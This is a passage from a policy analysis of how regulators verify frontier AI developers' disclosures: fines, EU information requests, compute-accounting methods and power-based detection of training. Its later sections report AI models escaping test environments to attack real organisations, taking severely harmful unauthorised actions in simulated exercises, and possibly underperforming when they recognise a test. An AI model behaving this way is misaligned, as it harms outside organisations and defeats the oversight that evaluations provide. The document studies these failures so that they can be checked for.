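| Usual deadline for serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
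| Outside check | Commission may test the model | None required | None required | Yearly audit |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### The lapsed federal duty

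The United States briefly had a national reporting duty. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require companies to report when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The order also covered anyone who owned a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster, running at full capacity, would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Its owner would have had to report it even if another company trained models there, and the government could have compared the two sets of reports.

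In 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Companies would have described what they did in the past quarter and what they planned for the next six months, and shared the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), submitted on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argued that companies tend to report average test results and that the bureau should also see the raw data, because a single extreme result may matter most. It also proposed a registry of large groups of chips, with reports from chip makers and data centres as a check on what developers said.

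The bureau had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no general federal duty to report large training runs appears to have replaced it. A later executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. The American reporting duties are therefore less secure than their text suggests.

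### Are the fines large enough?

The hypothetical company in the first section stood to lose $100 million by reporting honestly and faced a fine of at most $1 million, so it did better to stay silent unless the chance of detection exceeded 99%. California's maximum fine for a violation is also $1 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois can fine a company $3 million for a repeat violation, but even at that amount the break-even chance of detection is 97%.

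Under the EU's ceiling, the Commission can fine the company up to $300 million if its worldwide turnover is $10 billion. That is three times what the company hoped to save, so the break-even chance of detection falls to 25%.

These figures use the maximum fine for one violation. A California prosecutor might be able to count several violations, while the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate and will rarely impose the maximum. But Article 101 of the AI Act also covers negligence, and it sets the same 3% ceiling for giving incomplete information or refusing access to a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a ceiling of 1% for these offences, which doesn't match the text of Article 101. SB 53, by contrast, excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This protects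 honest mistakes but also weakens the incentive to look hard for risks.

Companies may fear corrective orders more than fines. The Commission can restrict a model's availability, or order the provider to withdraw or recall it. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. It is less clear whether such orders encourage honesty, because an order to withdraw a model could follow from an honest report as well as from a discovered lie. The threat of one therefore makes disclosure riskier, as well as making it worse to be caught lying.

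### The first requests from Brussels

The EU's duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. During that year the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as still the Commission's first choice, with formal powers for when they are not enough.

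Those powers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The 24 August date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Euractiv and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) both reported the requests on 26 August.

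The European Commission sent questions about safety to some developers of the most advanced AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. Some providers got no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

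The other requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. Many developers had published only a cursory summary of their training content, or none, and the Commission wrote to those that had not published the required form or had ignored its informal questions. Not every missing summary is a violation, because providers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025. But because the summaries must be public, the Commission could find these gaps without any help from the companies.

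A missing notice about a model above 10^25 FLOP is much harder to spot, because developers send the notices to the Commission and need not publish them. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not seem to have published this list as of early December 2026. If it did, a competitor or an employee could notice that a model was missing from it.

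In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers. Both had disclosed over the summer that their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had hit European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. The developers' replies arrived on 24 November.

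On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules.

The case may depend on whether the Act applied at all. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, which would exclude a model still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This is the third failure condition, in which a declarant decides what the definition covers, and here the declarant's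 reading is at least arguable. SB 53 leaves less room for this argument because it explicitly mentions internal use.

Four months without a fine is weak evidence of whether the Commission will use its powers. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law taking effect, and the early cases under it brought no fines in the first year either. But acting now carries more political risk. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July.

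### What a regulator could learn that a developer did not volunteer

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand any information it needs to judge whether a provider complies. The provider writes the answer, so this is largely another round of self-disclosure, though the provider can be fined for leaving things out. Internal documents from before the request are better evidence because, like the Soviet whaling fleets' secret logs, they weren't written for a regulator. The Commission can ask for those too, but it has to know or guess that they exist. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores the first request can expect a second one before it faces a fine.

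Testing the model gives the Commission information that the provider doesn't control. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, and it can appoint independent experts to do this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the Commission may demand, including the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training), the computers that run it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't see what the testers tried. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it won't have to rely only on what providers tell it.

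All this helps most with checking whether what providers declare is correct. If a provider states that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, a tester can check by trying to get that help from it. But access to a declared model won't reveal an undeclared one. The Commission can designate a model that nobody notified it of, but only once it learns that the model exists. It will learn of any model that the public can use, but a model kept for internal work may be known only to the developer's staff.

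The company that owns the computers would be the obvious outside source. But none of the duties described above falls on cloud companies or chip makers as such, so regulators have no equivalent of the wage reports that employers send to a tax agency. According to Mondaq, the AI Office may inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, but Mondaq does not list such inspections among the office's powers over the models themselves.

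The AI Office has opened an anonymous reporting channel for anyone with a professional connection to a model provider, including contractors. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who is writing. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain about that model's provider. Help Net Security reports that the general complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models, so ordinary users can't use it to complain about breaches of those duties.

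SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, and lets those employees sue. It protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to learn of an unreported incident might not qualify. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only developers' reports and "may" review the public's.

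SB 53 gives no California agency a right comparable to the Commission's to test models. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in its brief *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. The attorney general can demand documents in a lawsuit, but first needs a reason to sue. New York's supervisors will be able to write further rules, so they could ask for more than New York's act now requires.

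The AI Office also needs staff to use its powers. In July it had 145, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. Virkkunen had earlier said the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those teams must now read replies from more than 30 companies, pursue the two largest cases and prepare to test models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office and can alert it to a dangerous model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and Article 52, but its members are not investigators.

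The fifth failure condition, an authority that cannot or will not act, therefore holds partly in Europe. The AI Office can probably examine a few developers closely but would struggle to do so for all of them every year. A developer outside the top handful has good reason to think that nobody will check its answers soon.

### The case for starting with disclosure

Regulators have sensible reasons to begin with reports and add checks later. One is that checking takes expertise. The Danish tax agency could audit thousands of people because it already had trained auditors and knew what a false return looked like. Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. A regulator that had to test every model before hiring such people would either test them badly or delay harmless releases.

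Verification also creates risks. A copy of a model's weights on a government computer is one more copy that someone could steal, and a detailed account of how a model evaded its safeguards could help others reproduce the evasion. SB 53 addresses such risks by letting developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. Developers must describe and justify each redaction where they can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This retention rule gives later investigators a file to examine, which the heirs of Swiss bank customers often lacked.

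The strongest reason to start with reporting is that nobody yet knows what good rules for these models look like. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. A legislature that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report proposes trusting developers, who have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the developers' claims. Legislators can learn from these disclosures before they write stricter rules.

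The verification half of this approach is still weak in California. Singer and colleagues write that the approach empowers public bodies to verify developers' statements, whereas ARI finds no systematic way to do so in SB 53. The two views differ little in practice. The law lets the attorney general punish a false statement but doesn't assign anyone to look for one, and Singer and colleagues agree that California has to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They know the law well, though some of them have a stake in it. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the state report that first proposed the approach and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

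ARI raises another problem that verification alone would not solve. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but sets no minimum standard for the commitments in them. A company could write that it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and an auditor would have to confirm that it had followed its framework. It could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version with a justification. Neither would be under-reporting, because the company's declaration would be true.

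Incomplete reports could also mislead legislators who use them as evidence for future rules. If ten critical incidents happen in a year and developers report only two, legislators would see the same record as in a year with two incidents and perfect reporting, and might conclude that they need no stricter checks. Randomly checking developers' internal incident records could distinguish the two cases, much as random audits revealed what Danish tax returns left out. Illinois's auditors could do this from 2028 if they look for unreported incidents as well as confirming that the company has a reporting procedure.

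## Training compute: what can be left out and what outsiders can check

The laws in the EU, California and New York impose duties based on training compute, which the developer calculates itself. No regulator monitors the chips during training, so the figure's reliability depends largely on how the developer calculates it and who else could check it.

Guidelines by the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to calculate it. One starts from the hardware:

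C = N × L × H × U.

N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, and H is a chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieve. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 40,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, the chips would perform 3.11×10^26 operations. They would perform 1.56×10^26 at 50% utilisation, which the Commission assumes in its worked examples, 1.24×10^26 at 40%, and 9.3×10^25 at 30%. The threshold in California and New York is 10^26, so the model would count as a frontier model there at 40% utilisation but not at 30%. Two engineers could honestly disagree by that much before training starts.

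The other method starts from the model. For many language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. Each token takes about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore takes 1.2×10^26 operations. Nobody has to guess the utilisation, so a developer that has finished training has little excuse for a large error.

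Both formulas can give wrong figures. Chips run faster with less precise numbers, but the guidelines count operations the same way at any precision. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers but enters the chip's 16-bit speed would report roughly half the true figure at the same utilisation. The second formula fits only "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so an outsider who enters the total number of parameters gets a figure that is too high.

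The EU accepts an estimate if the provider's best judgement is that it lies within 30% of the truth, measured as a share of the reported figure. A provider could therefore report 7.7×10^24 FLOP for a model that took 10^25. It may not use the margin to lower a figure it knows to be right, but an outsider would struggle to tell a deliberate reduction from an honest estimate. The provider has to document its method and assumptions, which an investigator can at least test. California's SB 53 sets no margin.

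### What goes into the count

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. SB 53, which is much shorter, counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, and leaves the rest unspecified. New York's amended act is similar to SB 53.

| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
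|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Training other models that the developer merges into this one | Counts | Not specified |
| Generating private synthetic data, even if discarded | Counts | Not specified |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not specified |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Need not count | Not specified |
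| Repeating operations to save memory | Need not count | Not specified |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | Need not count | Not specified |
| Testing the model | Need not count | Not specified |

Counting repeated operations can put a model over a compute threshold. Training produces intermediate results that take up a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them when needed. If they recalculate all of them, each token takes about eight operations per parameter instead of six. The EU's rule leaves out the repeated operations, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 8.6×10^25 operations, although the chips performed 1.15×10^26. SB 53 doesn't specify which figure to compare with its threshold of 10^26.

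Synthetic data is training material written by another model. Say a developer trains a model with 8.4×10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold of 10^25 for stricter duties. It also had a 400-billion-parameter model write 4 trillion tokens of training data, and kept a tenth of them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing them all took another 3.2×10^24 operations. The guidelines require the developer to count all of these, which brings the total to 1.16×10^25. If it counted only the tokens it kept, the total would be 8.7×10^24, and the stricter duties would not apply.

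*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asks for the duty to track compute used to generate synthetic data to be removed. It argues that a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training material, so the two are not directly connected. This is a fair complaint about bookkeeping, but the Commission counts the compute used for discarded data because a developer that picks the best tenth of its data needs to generate the other nine tenths in order to choose.

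In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A developer might use 2×10^26 operations to train the larger model and 5×10^24 to train the smaller one. The larger model's training isn't included in the smaller model's count, although much of the smaller model's ability comes from it. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany an essay in favour of strict limits on AI, instead propose counting every computation whose result, if different, could have changed the model's output. This would include the larger model, but also any chatbot that wrote a web page in the training data. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from the rest of the internet.

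Providers can leave most abandoned runs out of the EU count. They need not include a failed run if none of its parameters or data carry over into the final model, even if people learned something from it. But if a provider uses the old parameters as a starting point, the compute used to produce those parameters counts.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It then has to document only the modification. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so the company may not know the original figure. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines provide fixed thresholds for when the figure is unknown. SB 53 has no comparable cut-off.

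Developers can make all of these omissions without lying. American developers can choose among several defensible readings of the rules, much as Swiss banks could choose what made an account dormant. The EU's list leaves less room for choice, though that may not last. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, warns that every definition gives developers a reason to design training methods that satisfy its wording but not its purpose. It recommends counting everything that directly changes a model's parameters unless a clear criterion excludes it.

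### Records that the developer does not control

Several other parties hold facts that bear on the hardware formula, though none of them sees all of it.

| Who | What their records could show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | How many chips of each type a customer bought | Where the chips are now and what they do |
| Cloud providers | Which chips a customer used, for how long and how they were connected | Work on the customer's own chips or at another provider |
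| Power suppliers | How much electricity a site uses and when | Whether the load is AI training or, say, climate simulation |
| Satellite observers | Large buildings, cooling equipment and heat | What is inside |

Cloud records come closest to an employer's wage report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or control chips and rated these records as usable today, because providers already keep them for billing and fraud detection. Software can also use such data to guess what kind of work a customer is doing. In one set of tests, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the customers in those tests were not trying to hide what they were doing.

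Records of training compute are less independent of the developer than an employer's records are of the taxpayer. Google trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designs, so most of the relevant records are its own. Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers that rent their chips, and any cloud company would hesitate to report a customer that spends billions. A bank had the same conflict of interest when it checked whether a wealthy client's company was "active".

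Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to identify customers who use very large amounts of compute, as banks must under money-laundering rules. They find it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators a right to the data. A customer could divide its work among several providers, so someone would have to add up the records from each.

A site's electricity use puts a rough upper limit on how much computing it could have done. If each of the 40,000 chips in the example needs 1 kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the site draws 40 megawatts and uses about 86 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days. An electricity supplier that knew the chip's specifications could calculate from those two figures that the site performed at most about 3.1×10^26 operations. Small runs are much harder to notice. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training,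 an average of 150 kilowatts.

Satellites can find large sites, but several smaller data centres can now train a model together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore think tracking chips is more reliable than looking for hidden buildings. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so an authority could start counting them at the factory. It would have to start before the chips spread, because old sales records don't show where a chip is now.

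### Estimates from public information

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can apply the second formula. The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, at about 3.8×10^25 operations. This corresponds to 15 to 16 trillion tokens. Developers of closed models such as GPT-4 have published no official figures.

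If a company doesn't disclose its training compute, outsiders have to estimate it from reports about chips, costs and training time. If an analyst knows only that the company used between 50,000 and 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 60 to 120 days at 30% to 40% utilisation, the total could be anywhere from 7.8×10^25 to 4.1×10^26 operations. That range spans a factor of about five, even though no single input is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

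The EU uses 10^23 training operations as a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose at all. By the summer of 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that publishes estimates of training compute, had found at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. For more than a third of these models, it was uncertain even whether they passed the threshold.

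A regulator can also estimate training compute from a model's performance. More training compute generally produces better results, so Erben and colleagues recommend investigating models that do unusually well for the compute their developers report. The developer may have under-reported, or it may have found a better training method. Outside estimates can therefore help a regulator choose which developers to question, but they are too imprecise to prove a violation unless the developer is far above the threshold.

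A regulator can also check the developer's own figures against each other. Erben and colleagues want providers to report both calculations. Suppose the developer in the first example reports using 40,000 chips for 90 days but claims that its model took only 6×10^25 operations. The chips would then have run at 19% of their peak speed. A badly run project could explain such a low figure, but the regulator could ask the developer to account for it. The comparison is more useful if a cloud provider confirms the number of chips and days, since a developer that invents one figure can adjust the other to match.

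### Compute accounting

All these checks start from a known model. In compute accounting, a verifier instead looks at the chips and works out whether their declared uses leave enough capacity for a large undeclared training run. Scher and Thiergart describe this method for verifying states' compliance with international agreements, but a regulator could use the same steps with a company.

1. Inspectors establish how many AI chips a data centre has and make sure that none leave unnoticed, for example by counting them and installing cameras.
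2. They set aside facilities that are too small to matter.
3. The operator keeps a register of what its chips do.
4. The inspectors test a sample of the entries, for instance by running part of a declared job again on computers that both sides trust.
5. They subtract the verified work from the total and calculate what the remaining chip-hours could have produced.

Over 90 days, 40,000 chips provide 86.4 million chip-hours. The register might show 60 million hours of answering users' questions, 20 million hours of small training runs and 4 million hours of repairs. This leaves 2.4 million hours unaccounted for, in which the chips could have performed at most 8.6×10^24 operations, even at their peak speed. No undeclared run above 10^25 operations fits into that gap. But the same gap in four consecutive quarters would add up to 3.5×10^25 operations, so inspectors have to consider the longest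 practical training run.

Outsiders also need to know how long the declared jobs should have taken. If the operator could have answered the same questions in 50 million hours instead of 60 million, another 10 million hours are unexplained. At 40% utilisation, those hours would be enough for 1.4×10^25 operations. Rerunning a sample of the work helps because it shows how fast the job can run as well as whether it was real.

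Like the calculation of material unaccounted for in nuclear safeguards, the subtraction can't reveal chips that never entered the inspectors' count.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declarations are correct from checking that they are complete. To check that declared uses are described correctly, a verifier has to confirm that a model was trained as its developer claims and that its test results are genuine. To check that no uses have gone undeclared, it has to account for all the work in known data centres and then establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

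Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover every part of the problem, so the whole system would not fail if one layer did.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that states may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
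| Analog sensors | Meters record signs of activity such as power use, and trusted computers check that the declared work adds up | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the checks |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
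| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence through informants and electronic surveillance | Other countries can't easily check it |

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology and have precedents. Kamel's defection and Tormosov's hidden whale passports did more to expose Iraq and the Soviet whalers than most instruments could have. The three technical layers are mainly a research programme. Baker and colleagues drew on earlier work and 18 interviews with experts to outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that violators could get round the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress. Their system has to work against a state that is determined to cheat, so a regulator that can order a company to admit inspectors could manage with less.

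### Recognising training from its power use

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since made one of the sensor methods more concrete. It tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could be used to detect that a site is training a large model when the operator says it is only serving users.

In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Chips that serve users handle a constantly changing mix of requests, so their power use has no steady rhythm. The training rhythm drifts because one overheated chip or slow network link delays all the chips, so a test that looks for a single fixed frequency soon stops detecting it.

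Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar that can follow a drifting tone. They cut each five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames and measured how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stood out in each frame. A program then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score,

V = (1/n) × (sum of all Lⱼ − λ × sum of all jumps),

where n is the number of frames and Lⱼ measures how far the chosen frequency stands above the typical level in frame j. A jump is the change of frequency from one frame to the next, and λ sets the penalty for it. A real rhythm scores well because it stays strong while moving slowly. Random fluctuations are strong at one frequency now and at a distant one eight seconds later, so the penalty eats up their score.

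The team set the alarm to go off in 1% of recordings that contained no large training run. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, it detected at least 96% of training runs. It detected all of them when the rhythm drifted little or moderately, whereas the better of two simpler tests detected 98% when the rhythm was steady and 23% when it drifted moderately. Operators can lower the detection rate by disguising their training, but the most effective disguise in the simulations made training much more expensive.

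A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate per window would raise about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues solve this by combining the evidence from many windows. Over 2,000 simulated days without such a run, the combined test raised three false alarms in total.

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Billing meters are far too slow, but the requirements are modest, and a verifier could clamp a suitable meter onto an existing cable.

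These results come from a computer model, not from a working data centre. The training half relies on published measurements of chips and data centres. Kimpson and colleagues based the other half, the power use of chips serving users, on how such systems work and have not checked it against real recordings. If that power use is more rhythmic than they assumed, honest operators will set off more alarms. Some honest work, such as processing a large batch of documents in regular steps, is likely to set off alarms anyway. Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. There is now a simulated rate, and the obvious next step is a test at a real site with many chips.

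Even if it worked perfectly, the meter could detect activity with the rhythm of training but could not measure how many operations it takes. Most large developers train models openly and legally, so the regulator would learn nothing new from an alarm at their main site. The method is more useful at a site where a developer claims to do no training, because it would help confirm that part of the developer's compute account.

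### What exists today

Ansari found that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical means of checking reported compute or finding undisclosed runs, and relied on what developers told them.

Some checks need no new technology. Cloud companies have usage records, electricity meters give a rough idea of a site's size, and satellites can photograph it. Inspectors could start counting chips now if they had the right to enter. The main obstacle is legal access. The lapsed American executive order is a weak precedent for reporting by cloud providers because its reporting rule never took effect, though Ansari treats the order as proof that such reporting is workable.

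Both the power meter of Kimpson and colleagues and software that classifies customers' work have passed tests, but only with cooperative users or simulated data. Two studies that Kimpson and colleagues cite used real chips and recognised training with 97% and 98% accuracy. Those studies relied on a fast probe on a chip's power cables and on the chip's own counters, and a regulator may never get such close access.

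A tamper-resistant meter on the chip remains a proposal. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but those counters are meant for finding faults, and the chip's own control software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure mechanisms, and that these would take another four years to reach enough data centres. Scher and Thiergart think one design that would work with existing chips could be ready for use in less than two years, but they conclude that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research first.

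Waiting is risky because chip production may not stay concentrated in a few companies. Ansari argues that the secure hardware could take about as long to develop as the period in which a few manufacturers can still be made to install it everywhere.

### Cost, secrecy and better algorithms

Some checks cost far more than others. Reporting two calculations instead of one takes an engineer a few hours, and a power meter costs little compared with a data centre. Replacing insecure chips, or building trusted computers to repeat a sample of the work, could be very expensive. That expense is hard to justify for a law that requires only a notice and some safety documents, but easier to justify if two rival states have agreed to limit their largest training runs.

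Developers also have a reasonable interest in secrecy. Erben and colleagues want a notice to include the number and type of chips, the training time, the expected utilisation and the basic design of the model, so that it can be checked. A competitor could learn from these details how a developer spends its money and how efficiently it trains. Cloud companies, too, promise their customers confidentiality. Both concerns make companies less willing to report honestly.

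*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes to reduce the conflict by putting each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor. The second processor would track the chip's work and erase its secret keys if anyone opened the case. Together, many such devices could certify that training a model took fewer than, say, 10^25 operations, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. That would be enough for a regulator that only needs to know whether the model crossed that threshold. But the design has to withstand attacks by states, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security.

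The objection about better algorithms is harder to answer because it would apply even if every report were exact. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for some capability fell by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years and fall below the American thresholds. The count also leaves out some gains, because recent models can improve their answers by doing more computation after training, when they are used.

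Developers have been building larger models, so more models exceed any fixed threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and governments had asked it to. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Whether to raise or lower it depends on whether the law is meant to follow the leading developers or to cover every model with a dangerous ability.

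Compute is a good measure for the first purpose, since whoever trains the largest models needs a lot of chips, money and electricity, and outsiders can see some of each. It becomes a worse measure for the second purpose every year. A developer that trains a dangerous model with 9×10^24 operations doesn't have to notify the Commission under the compute test, and a perfect audit of its chips would confirm that it had obeyed the rule. The Commission can still designate such a model based on its capabilities, but it needs evidence of them, which a count of operations doesn't provide.

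## Capabilities and incidents: what developers do not look for or need not report

Evidence of what a model can do has to come from tests. A bank already has an exact record of a customer's balance, but a developer has no record of whether its model can break into computers until someone tests for it. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything the model can do. They can give the model more attempts, more time or better tools, and switch off the safeguards that make it refuse.

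If a model succeeds at a hard task in 2% of its attempts, a tester has an 18% chance of seeing at least one success in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. A developer that stops after ten will probably report in good faith that the model can't do the task. Even a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail all ten attempts in about 6% of such tests. A regulator who reads only that the developer found no dangerous capability can't tell whether the model lacks the capability or the test was too weak to reveal it.

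Some models may also underperform on purpose when they recognise a test.

### Tests that missed something

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic but noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more. It also thought the results might be too favourable because the model could tell when it was being tested.

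In January 2026, about two months before METR's review, an early version of the same model had also broken into other organisations' systems during a hacking test. Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR had assessed the finished model, so even a better test might not have revealed the break-in, but the logs from January would have.

Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, missed a more serious problem. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mythos 5 had also attacked real systems in one of Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that the model could not solve without going beyond the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action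 in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

Pre-release tests had missed behaviour this common because Anthropic had never run an exercise of that kind. The percentages may not apply to real systems, since the newer models did harm only after saying that their surroundings were simulated.

Outside testers also miss incidents. Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for Anthropic, ran a test environment that was supposed to be offline but had internet access by mistake. Claude models broke into real organisations from it, and neither company noticed until Anthropic searched its own transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did.

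### The Hugging Face breach

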